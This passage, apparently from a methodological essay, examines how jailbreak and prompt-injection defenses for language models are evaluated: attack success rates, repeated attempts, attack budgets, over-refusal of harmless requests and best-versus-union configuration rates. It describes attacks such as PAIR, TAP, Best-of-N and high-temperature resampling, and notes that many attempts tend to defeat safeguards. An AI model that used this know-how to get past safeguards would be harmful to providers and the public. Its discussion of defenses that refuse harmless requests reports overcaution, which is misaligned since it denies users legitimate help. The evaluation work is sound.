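No defense could lower model B's ASR by more than 4 points. Statisticians call this a floor effect. When results are reported as defense success rates, the floor becomes a ceiling, so TERM could have added at most 5 points on Llama-3.2-3B. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, dropped two popular sets of requests because the ASR without any defense was only 0.7% on AdvBench and 2.2% on JailbreakBench.

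A model's own refusals can hide the complete failure of a defense. WildGuard reads only text, and in one of the tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues it blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as text but none of the same requests sent as images. The target model, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused most of them by itself, so the ASR with the guard was 0% for text and 4% for images. On Pixtral-12B, which complies much more often, the same guard lowered the ASR from 45% to 0% for text but only from 60% to 59% for images.

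Switching to relative reductions doesn't help much when an attack rarely succeeds even without the defense. If it succeeds on three of 100 requests without the defense and on one with it, the relative reduction is 67%, but that is a difference of only two requests.

A very strong attack causes the opposite problem. Suppose an attacker gets ten independent attempts at each request and needs only one to succeed, and a defense cuts the chance of success per attempt from 90% to 50%. The ASR would still be 99.9% with the defense, so the defense would look useless.

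Testers can avoid both problems by choosing models, requests and attacks for which the attack success rate without the defense is well away from 0% and 100%. The result then describes cases where the defense has room to lower that rate, so a company whose model already refuses almost everything should expect a smaller benefit in percentage points.

### Blocked and newly successful requests

A fall in ASR is a net figure. On model A, the defense may have blocked 40 of the 80 requests that succeeded before and left the other 20 alone. It may also have blocked 50 and made ten of the previously refused requests succeed. The ASR is 40% in both cases. Two further measures tell them apart:

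- Blocked share = requests that succeeded before and now fail / all requests that succeeded before
- Newly successful share = requests that failed before and now succeed / all requests that failed before

The blocked share is 50% in the first case and 62.5% in the second, and the newly successful share is 0% and 50%. The two measures determine the fall in ASR:

p₀ − p₁ = p₀ × blocked share − (1 − p₀) × newly successful share

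For the second case this gives 0.8 × 62.5% − 0.2 × 50%, or 40 points. The ten new successes matter to a developer because they suggest that the defense is interfering with the model's own refusals.

Defenses sometimes make a model less safe. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested 11 defenses on six open-weight models, using unsafe requests with no attack. PriorityGoal, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, lowered the share of unsafe requests that Mistral-7B answered from 28.0% to 10.6%, but raised it from 7.5% to 25.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. With PriorityGoal, Llama must have answered about a fifth of the requests it had previously refused, or more if the defense also blocked some that it had previously answered.

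Some studies measure only the blocked share. They collect attacks that succeeded on the undefended model and replay them with the defense in place. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) did this with attacks that manipulate a model's decisions without changing the facts of the case. No prompt-based defense blocked more than 52% of them on any locally run model, and one defense blocked only two of 57 on one model. Such a replay can't find newly successful requests, because it leaves out every attack that failed before. It also flatters the defense. When the attack ran afresh against each defense, the ASR fell by only 24% to 38%, about half the replay figure for all but one of the defenses. (A later section covers attacks that adapt to a defense.)

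Chance affects both the share of successful attacks that a defense appears to block and the share of failed attacks that it appears to make succeed. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated an attack on 100 requests with a new random seed and got the same total, 72 successes on the undefended model. But about a quarter of the individual requests changed outcome between the two runs. Because the totals were equal, roughly 12 changed in each direction. A defense that did nothing would therefore seem to block about 17% of the successful requests and to make over 40% of the failed ones succeed. Testers who report these shares should run the undefended model twice and show how many outcomes change without any defense.

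### Requests that distort the baseline

Even a careful before-and-after comparison can go wrong if some of the requests counted as harmful are harmless. The plain-request rates of 31% to 52% that Chouldechova and colleagues questioned come from *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Chu and colleagues sent ten requests for each of 16 types of policy violation to nine models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over the models, the plain-request rate was 3% for illegal activities and 94% for undisclosed use of AI. Six categories had rates of 78% or more and accounted for over three quarters of all successes. The other ten averaged about 15%.

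Chu and colleagues suspect that developers paid less attention to the six categories in safety training because these categories seem less harmful. In Chu and colleagues' study, two annotators had checked that every request broke the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that many of the requests don't break it. In the political category, most of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something that the policy prohibits, so an honest "yes" may count as a successful attack. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation among them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined only this category in full detail, so Chu and colleagues may still be partly right about the others.

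Harmless requests in a test set can make a defense that stops no harmful answers look far better than one that stops half of them. Suppose 40 of 100 requests are really harmless. The undefended model answers all 40, as it should, and six of the 60 harmful ones, for an ASR of 46%. One defense stops three of the six harmful answers and leaves the harmless requests alone, which lowers the ASR to 43%. Another defense refuses half of the harmless requests and stops none of the harmful answers, which lowers the ASR to 26%.

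Poorly chosen test requests can also make an attack look like a defense. On Llama 3.1, Chu and colleagues' 17 attacks had an average success rate of 26%, but the plain-request rate was 39%. For undisclosed AI use, the model complied with every plain request but with only 41% under attack. They think the model's safeguards were reacting to the wording of the attacks. If so, a defense tested only under attack would start from a baseline lower than the plain-request rate. Papers should therefore report the plain-request rate beside the undefended rate, and check the requests whenever the plain-request rate is high.

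### Refusing everything

A program that refuses every message has an ASR of 0%, whatever the attack or model. It would get the best possible score on all four scales above, with a blocked share of 100% and no newly successful requests. The only way to tell it from a good defense is to measure how often it refuses harmless requests.

A defense can block more attacks but also refuse many harmless requests, as Dang and colleagues found when they tested incomplete versions of TERM. One version lacked the component that accumulates the warning signal while the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, it resisted 94.0% of attacks, while the best of seven rival defenses resisted 91.9%. But it refused 83.4% of harmless requests, compared with 2.1% for the best rival. In the study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the strictest defense, Self-Defend, reduced the share of unsafe requests that Gemma-2-9B answered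 from 11.1% to 0%, but the model fully refused more than half of the safe requests from the XSTest test set.

XSTest consists of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, each paired with similar-looking requests that are unsafe. It is meant to be difficult. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found that two defenses raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 points, but refused less than 1% of easier, ordinary questions about science, mathematics and coding.

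The choice of harmless requests can reverse a ranking of guards. Zhang, Guan and colleagues scored each guard by the share of harmful requests it blocked minus the share of harmless ones it blocked. With ordinary harmless requests, WildGuard scored 87 points and Llama Guard 3 scored 80. With deliberately difficult ones, WildGuard scored 22 because it blocked 78 of the 100 requests, while Llama Guard 3 scored 71. Ordinary requests better reflect what most users would experience, but difficult ones matter more to people who often ask about sensitive subjects, such as nurses or security researchers.

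For AI agents, the share of harmless tasks completed is probably a better measure of usefulness than refusals. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Kimi K2.5 completed 87.8% of its tasks without a defense and 98.9% with Spotlighting, so a defense doesn't always make a model less useful. However, Spotlighting did not lower Kimi K2.5's ASR.

Many papers still measure refusals of harmless requests badly or not at all. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested four defenses but checked only three of them on harmless prompts. The fourth, a safety reminder in the system prompt, worked best, lowering attack success by 40 points on each of two models. The other three blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but a defense that wrongly blocks a quarter of harmless requests would still pass such a test about 6% of the time.

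### A layered defense on two models

Bayoumi and colleagues report nearly everything needed for this kind of comparison. In November 2026 they tested three defenses on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. The self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message, while spotlighting, as used in this study, marks the message itself as data. The layered defense combines the two and has the model check its own answer for harm before releasing it.

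They sent 300 HarmBench requests unaltered, then let a second language model attack the same 300 with up to ten attempts each. For harmless refusals they used the 250 safe requests in XSTest. All rates are in percent:

| Model | Defense | Plain requests | Under attack | Harmless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 9.6 |
| | Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 10.8 |
| | Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 |
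| | Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7 | 47.7 | 8.0 |
| | Self-reminder | 8.0 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
| | Spotlighting | 7.0 | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| | Layered | 4.0 | 11.7 | 25.6 |

Under attack, the layered defense reduced the ASR more on Llama than on Qwen by every measure. The ASR fell by 36.0 points on Llama and 29.3 on Qwen, the relative reductions were 75% and 39%, and the odds ratios were 0.15 and 0.28. On plain requests, the ASR fell by more points on Qwen (24.3 against 17.7) but by a larger percentage on Llama (82% against 71%).

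Whether the defense held up under attack on Qwen also depends on whether its effect is measured in absolute or relative terms. The attack created more successes for the defense to prevent, so the defense's effect grew from 24.3 to 29.3 percentage points even though the share of successes it prevented fell from 71% to 39%.

The layered defense also doubled refusals of harmless requests on Qwen and more than tripled them on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that its advantage does not come from refusing more, since refusals of XSTest's unsafe requests hardly changed (from 88.5% to 90.0% on Qwen and from 96.5% to 98.0% on Llama). This argument is not very convincing, because nearly all the additional refusals on XSTest were of harmless requests. The gap between unsafe and harmless refusal rates narrowed from 78.9 to 70.4 points on Qwen and from 88.5 to 72.4 on Llama, partly because the models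 already refused most of the unsafe requests and had little room to refuse more. The HarmBench results are much better evidence that the defense stops harmful answers.

Most of the refusals of harmless requests seem to come from the changes to the prompt. The final check on the answer caused only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. On plain requests to Qwen, this check lowered the ASR from 18.3% to 9.7%. A defense with only the final check might therefore offer a better tradeoff, but no such defense was tested.

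Bayoumi and colleagues also calculated how many points each defense takes off ASR under attack for each point it adds to the refusal rate on harmless requests. On Qwen, the self-reminder does best, with 11.7 points, against 6.3 for spotlighting and 2.9 for the layered defense. But the self-reminder's figure depends on just three additional refusals among 250 requests, and three more would have halved it. On Llama, spotlighting does best, with 2.9 points, against 2.1 for the self-reminder and 2.0 for the layered defense.

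Nor is a point of ASR worth the same as a point of harmless refusals. Dang and colleagues simply subtract one rate from the other to get an overall score, which treats them as equal. In practice it depends on how common attacks are. If q is the share of requests that are attacks, then

Extra harmless refusals per prevented success = (1 − q) × rise in harmless refusals / (q × fall in ASR)

If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the layered defense on Qwen would refuse about 340 more harmless requests for each successful attack it prevented. That would be a bad trade for most kinds of harm, though perhaps not for help with a biological weapon. The real number is probably much lower, because XSTest is far harder than ordinary use. If the refusal rate for harmless requests rose by only half a percentage point in ordinary use, the number would be 17. Anyone deciding whether to install the defense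 would need to measure that rise on their own users' requests.

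## How the number of attempts changes the rate

A defense that stops 99 of every 100 attempts gives little protection against an attacker who can try hundreds of times. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p and therefore fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that two in a row fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the probability that all of K attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴷ. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so

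Chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

This chance grows quickly even when p is small:

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

A defense that lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 1% to 0.1% prevents 90% of successful attacks if the attacker tries once, but only about two thirds if the attacker tries 392 times.

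With enough attempts, almost any model will fail at least once. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models, and no model was immune (Dziemian, 2026). But if the attempts had been split equally, each model would have faced about 21,000, and even a model that failed an average of once in 10,000 attempts would have had about an 88% chance of failing at least once.

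The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next and that no attempt affects another. Many attacks revise their prompts after each refusal, which can raise p. A provider that suspends the attacker's account lowers p to zero. Repeating a prompt may also achieve nothing if the model runs at temperature zero, because it then nearly always gives the same response. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words.) The judge also has to be right every time, because false positives build up over attempts too, as a later section explains.

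### Requests with different chances of success

Some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. If request i has its own probability pᵢ, then

ASR at K attempts = 1 − (1/n) × Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ

Suppose every request in a test has a 10% chance of success per attempt. The ASR is 10% at one attempt and 99.5% at fifty. If instead a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR stays at 10% no matter how many attempts are made. A tester who makes one attempt at each request cannot tell these cases apart.

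A filter with an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt has the same one-attempt ASR as a filter that always blocks nine tenths of harmful requests and never blocks the rest. But an attacker with fifty attempts per request would defeat the first filter on nearly every request, and the second on only one tenth of them.

These two cases are the extremes. When attempts are independent, the ASR at K attempts is at least the one-attempt average and at most the value the formula gives for that average. If the probabilities differ between requests, the ASR is below this upper limit, because requests that already succeed most of the time gain little from further attempts.

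These limits apply to the hypothetical filter and warning text introduced at the start. The filter's ASR of 12% came from one attempt per request. With ten attempts, it could be anywhere from 12% to 72%, so we cannot say whether the filter would do better or worse than the warning text, which had an ASR of 18% with ten attempts. Only 3% of the responses collected with the warning text were successes. The formula gives 26% for ten attempts at that rate, but the ASR was 18% because some requests had more than one success.

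In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute's staff tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using prompt injection to try to make them carry out five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful script or sending a login code to a stranger.

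The average success rate over the five tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. An average of 20% of hijackings failed in all 25 attempts, whereas almost none would have if each had a 57% chance on every attempt. The single-attempt rate therefore understated the risk from repeated attempts, but calculating the 25-attempt rate from the 57% average would have overstated it.

### The best of 392 responses against one

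The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which Chouldechova and colleagues examine. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for the automated attack GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues drew eight responses with each of 49 configurations of these settings, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the judge decided whether that one was a success. For GCG, they ran 500 optimization steps on each request but generated only one response, using the prompt from the last step.

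The 89% therefore estimates how often the best of 392 responses succeeds, and the 31% estimates how often a single response does. If each response to a request had only a 1% chance of success, Generation Exploitation would succeed on that request about 98% of the time, assuming the scoring model finds the successful response. In their tests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model instead of the judge itself lowered the ASR only modestly. They suggest a fairer comparison in which GCG also gets 392 responses, one for each of 392 prompts from its 500 steps.

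To find out how much of the 89% came from repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 with 100 harmful requests. They drew 49 responses per request with each of the 49 configurations to compare one attempt with 49 attempts at the same setting. They also added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0.

On the 13B model, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% in almost all configurations and changed much only at the highest temperatures, but the 49-attempt ASR rose steadily as the settings became more random. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose from near zero to slightly above zero for others.

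A simplified example shows why this has such a large effect. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do. At a high temperature, the same 20 succeed 60% of the time and the other 80 succeed 10% of the time. The one-attempt ASR is 20% at both temperatures. With 49 attempts, it is still 20% at the low temperature but 99.5% at the high one.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the settings alone did not make the model more vulnerable, and that the high ASR came from combining random settings with many attempts. This conclusion fits the 13B model well. But on the 7B model, the one-attempt ASR rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings alone probably did make that model more vulnerable.

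Given the replication, GCG may even have been the stronger attack per response, since its 31% success rate is above the roughly 20% that resampling achieved with one attempt. But these figures come from separate experiments, so confirming this would require comparing the two attacks directly.

### Repeating the plain request

Repeated attempts can raise the success rate even without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each allowed about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline that used one response to each plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and counted a request as successful if any of its 50 responses was. The ASR was 83%.

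The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had a success rate of 88% on this model, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%. Repeating the request may therefore work about as well as the best of these attacks and better than most.

However, the two studies used different judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable. They expect the judges to agree on most responses, but I would want this checked, given how much Nguyen and colleagues' results depended on the judge. Some of the 160 requests were also harmless, so the 83% may include answers that nobody needs to prevent.

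Even so, the result is a strong reason to give the baseline as many attempts as the attack. If an attack gets 50 attempts, the plain request should also get 50, at a temperature where its responses vary. Otherwise we cannot tell whether the attack or the repetition caused the successes. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a baseline that is harder to beat, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text of the request before each attempt.

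If the plain-request rate in a test of a defense comes from one response while the undefended and defended rates come from ten, the attack will look more powerful than it is.

### One budget for every attack

He et al. designed the Fair-ASR protocol, published in August 2026, to compare attacks at equal numbers of attempts. They count each response from the target model as one target call and allow every attack the same maximum number of calls, B, per request. Testing on each request stops at the first success. The ASR at budget B is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within B calls.

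The counting rules prevent attacks from making uncounted calls. Refusals, blocked responses, and responses that some attacks collect in a warm-up phase before the real attempts all count as calls. If a provider's interface returns ten responses at once, they count as ten calls. The attack may adapt to earlier responses, but the target model receives only the current prompt.

He and colleagues ran the target models at temperature 0, so their attacks gained from sending new prompts, not from resampling as in the Llama 2 experiments. An attack with a fixed set of templates, such as CodeAttack's eight, has no new prompts to send after the last template, so allowing more attempts does not change its ASR.

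They recommend plotting the ASR at every budget from 1 to B, because which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100 calls. Two papers that each reported only one of these budgets would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which attack is stronger.

This reversal could not happen if each attack had one fixed chance of success on all requests, because the attack with the higher chance would then lead at every budget. TAP did well on the easier requests and then slowed down. After five calls, it had not succeeded on 79 of the 200 requests, and it succeeded on 62 of those by the hundredth call. Best-of-N had 113 left after five calls and succeeded on 105 of them by the hundredth. TAP's lead after five calls was 34 requests, but Best-of-N's final lead was only nine,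 and He et al. warn against reading much into small differences at a single budget.

Averages over the five target models show similar changes. These are the results for five attacks on the requests from JailbreakBench, in percent:

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
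| 10 | 92.4 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 54.4 |

Of the eight attacks that He and colleagues ranked, PAIR had the lowest success rate at one call, the third highest at five and the sixth highest at 100. ReNeLLM had the highest rate at every budget, so we can call it the strongest of the eight on this panel without specifying a number of calls.

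Best-of-N's random changes worked much less well on newer models. Its average ASR on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0% at one call and 7.0% at 20. He et al. used a different judge for these models, which may account for part of the difference. Best-of-N's success with many attempts on older models therefore doesn't indicate how well repetition alone would work for an attacker today.

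The same kind of curve would be useful for evaluating defenses. If a defense lowers the ASR at five calls but the defended and undefended curves meet at 100, the defense only delays the attacker. If the gap remains, the defense probably prevents that attack from succeeding on some requests, at least within 100 calls.

### Target calls or total computation

Attacks that make the same number of target calls can differ in total effort. Many also call an attacker model to write their prompts, and He and colleagues count these calls separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call per request to reach an ASR of 60%, but it made an average of 17.5 attacker-model calls. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls to reach the same ASR but made an average of 7.1 attacker-model calls. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed four target calls and 30.3 attacker-model calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed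 82 target calls and 20.0 attacker-model calls.

One alternative is to give every attack the same total number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This total would include the operations used by the target model, the attacker model, any judge the attack uses and the optimization in attacks like GCG. Counting them all would prevent an attack from appearing to need little computation just because most of it happens outside the target model.

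He and colleagues give three reasons for preferring target calls:

- Every attack that works only through a model's inputs and outputs has to call the target model, but not every attack uses an attacker model or a judge.
- Providers limit how often a user can call a model, and repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account.
- Testers can count calls directly, whereas the developers of closed models generally don't publish how much computation a response takes.

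The second reason matters most to a company that offers its model over the internet. An attacker who rents a thousand extra processors still has to get each prompt past the company's monitoring. A single total would count computation on the attacker's own machines the same as calls that the company can see and block.

The argument is weaker for models with public weights, such as four of the five in He and colleagues' main test. Anyone can run these models privately, where no provider limits the number of calls, so the attacker's main constraint is computing power.

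The choice of budget can also change which attack wins. PAIR makes one attacker-model call for each target call, so it needed about 14 total calls per request to reach 60% on Llama-3.1-8B. ReNeLLM needed about 18. The attacker and target models were similar in size (7 and 8 billion parameters), so PAIR probably used less computation if the calls were of similar length. If the target model were a hundred times larger and the numbers of calls stayed the same, the attacker-model calls would add almost no computation, and ReNeLLM would win easily.

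Counting target calls also leaves out the length of the prompts and responses, the price of the calls and the human work of writing templates, as He et al. note. CodeAttack looks very efficient because the count excludes the time its designers spent on its eight templates. The count of attacker-model calls is also incomplete, because it excludes the separate filter that ReNeLLM uses to check its prompts. The protocol doesn't yet cover multi-turn attacks, where one attempt may consist of many calls.

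I think it is better to report target calls and attacker-model calls side by side, as He and colleagues do, than to combine them into one number. Readers can then apply whichever limit their own attackers face. I would also report total computation for open-weight models, where the necessary information is available.

### Attempts in developers' system cards

AI developers publish system cards, documents that describe a model and the tests run on it before release. Some now give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, includes a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions:

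| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The formula predicts 8.6% for Fable 5 at 15 attempts, about two points more than Gray Swan measured, so the chance of success probably varied between scenarios here too.

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had an ASR of 9.2% at 15 attempts, the lowest of any model from another developer. Most of the others had between 24% and 53%. These figures are reasonably comparable because Gray Swan used the same benchmark and counted attempts the same way, but the safeguards differed. Anthropic's classifiers passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public interfaces, which may or may not include extra protection. The benchmark therefore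 compares models together with their safeguards. It also predates Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced newer versions in November.

The system card also has a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which inspect the material an agent reads for injected instructions. These are the results with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned on:

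| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Scenarios with a success, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

On Fable 5.1, the probes prevented 78% of the otherwise successful attempts but fully protected only 13 of the 31 vulnerable scenarios, or 42%. The first figure is more relevant if an attacker gets one try, and the second if an attacker can make 200. Anthropic considers the second case deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the exact scenario, and they risk detection with every attempt.

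The number of attempts also changes the comparison between models. Without probes, the share of successful attempts was 3.5 times as high on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 5, but the attacker succeeded in almost as many scenarios on Opus 5 as on Fable 5.1.

An earlier Anthropic card showed an even larger effect of repetition. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the formula would have given a rate of 78.6% without safeguards by the eighth attempt.

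OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card reports that an average of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect prompt injection attempts succeeded against three versions of the model. At 200 attempts per scenario, an average of 3.77% could correspond to an ASR anywhere from 3.77% to almost 100%.

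This number for GPT-5.6 can't be soundly compared with Fable 5.1's 9.26% in the coding test or its 0.1% in the Gray Swan benchmark, because the attacks and scenarios differed too. GPT-5.6 would look safer than Fable 5.1 in the first comparison and far more vulnerable in the second.

Figures from the same developer can have a similar gap. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If these rates describe single attempts and every response that isn't a refusal counts as a success, the one-attempt ASR fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. With ten independent attempts, it could be anywhere from 8.5% to 59% for Astra and from 41% to 99.5% for Sol. Astra is very likely still more robust than Sol at ten attempts, but these averages cannot show by how much.

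## Highest rates: worst case or selected result

An attacker can spend extra attempts on different versions of an attack as well as on repeats of the same one. The developers of the hypothetical warning text, for example, ran an attack in five configurations of its settings and published only the highest rate, 18%. Suppose the other four rates were 6%, 5%, 4% and 2%. At least four figures could then describe how well the attack works:

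| Quantity | In the example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Best rate: the highest rate of any one configuration | 18% | How often someone who already knows the best settings would succeed |
| Mean rate: the average over the configurations | 7% | How often someone who picks one of the five at random would succeed |
| Union rate: the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded | 18% to 35% | How often someone who runs all five on every request would succeed |
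| Attainable rate: the highest rate that any attacker with a given budget could reach | Unknown | How well the defense would hold up against the strongest attack |

The union rate is a range because the five rates do not show which requests each configuration succeeded on. It is 18% if the weaker configurations succeeded only on requests where the best one did, and 35% if no two configurations succeeded on the same request.

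Write Sᵥᵢ = 1 if configuration v succeeds on request i, and 0 if not. With n requests,

Best rate = maxᵥ [(1/n) × Σᵢ Sᵥᵢ]

Union rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ [maxᵥ Sᵥᵢ]

The best rate is the success rate of the single configuration that worked on the most requests. The union rate counts a request as a success if any configuration worked on it, so it is always at least as high as the best rate.

Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so they cannot measure the attainable rate directly. Apart from chance and errors by the judge, the highest rate they report is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same budget could reach.

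Two attacks with nearly the same mean success rate can have very different union rates. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested prompt injection against GPT-5 on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. One version of the attack tailored its text to each combination and succeeded in 4.5% of runs. The other looked for a text that would work on many combinations and succeeded in 4.7%. But over four separate rounds of optimization, the tailored version succeeded at least once on about 14% of the combinations and the general version on 30%.

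### One attack in 36 configurations

In May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal reported the best, mean and union rates for an attack that disguises requests with a letter code, in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They tried six values for each of the attack's two settings, giving 36 configurations. They tested these on three small open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests, and used HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. Each model gave one response per request and configuration, or 3,600 in total.

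| Model | Best rate | Mean rate | Union rate | Variant Sensitivity Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.84 |

The last two columns are the measures that they want every paper on an adjustable attack to report. They call the union rate Union Coverage. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and mean rates as a share of the best rate:

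VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

A VSM of 0 means all configurations did equally well. On Mistral-7B, the VSM was 0.80 because the best rate was about five times the mean.

They also ran PAIR with three templates and one, two or three rounds of rewriting. On Mistral-7B, the best of these nine configurations succeeded on 69% of the requests and the mean was 39.7%, for a VSM of 0.43. For 88% of the requests, at least one of the three templates succeeded with three rounds.

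Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept the best rate as a fair measure of an attack's strongest configuration, but they object that readers cannot tell from it how the attack performs under other settings. An attack with a best rate of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 has a mean rate of only 16%, while one with a best rate of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 has a mean of 40%. Someone who could not tune the settings would do better with the second attack. Some papers publish a rate for each setting, but readers also need the results for individual requests to calculate the union.

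### What the two measures depend on

The mean rate, and therefore the VSM, depends on which configurations the testers include. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Without them, the same attack on the same model would still have a best rate of 17% and a union of 43%, but the mean would rise from 2.7% to 8.1% and the VSM would fall from 0.84 to 0.52.

The PAIR results have the same problem. Six of the nine configurations stopped after one or two rounds, and every template did better with three. With only the three-round configurations, the VSM on Mistral-7B falls from 0.43 to 0.14, so most of the original figure comes from including the shorter runs.

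The number of configurations also limits the VSM. If only one of V configurations ever succeeds, the VSM is 1 − 1/V, which is 0.5 for two configurations and 0.97 for 36. Two papers' VSMs are therefore comparable only if their configurations are similar in number and were chosen in a similar way.

Union Coverage never falls as testers add configurations, because a request counts as broken once any configuration breaks it. With 36 configurations, it reflects 36 attempts per request, while the best configuration's rate reflects one. Part of the gap may therefore come from repetition, as in the comparison of 392 responses with one. To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of varying the configuration, testers could run the best configuration 36 times, at a temperature where responses vary, and compare the union of those runs with the union over 36 different configurations.

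If each configuration on Llama-3.1-8B had succeeded at random, independently of the others, at least one would have succeeded on about 64% of requests. The actual figure is 43%, so the configurations tended to succeed on the same requests. The same rough calculation gives 93% for PAIR's three templates on Mistral-7B, where the actual figure is 88%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal call the templates complementary because they broke different requests, but three independent tries with the same success rates would also have done so.

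One of the attack's settings is the number of letters that the code leaves unchanged. On all three models, the configuration with the best rate in the table left all 26 unchanged, so by this definition the attack did not disguise those requests. On Mistral-7B, the 30 configurations that changed some letters had a best rate of 28% and a mean of 6%. Mistral-7B's 81% may therefore reflect how readily it answers undisguised requests more than the effect of the code. The plain-request rate on the same 100 requests would help to settle this.

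Even so, the union of 100% is informative about Mistral-7B, because someone allowed 36 tries at each request could have succeeded on all of them, if the judge was right about the responses. The figure should be reported with the number of tries.

### How chance raises the highest rate

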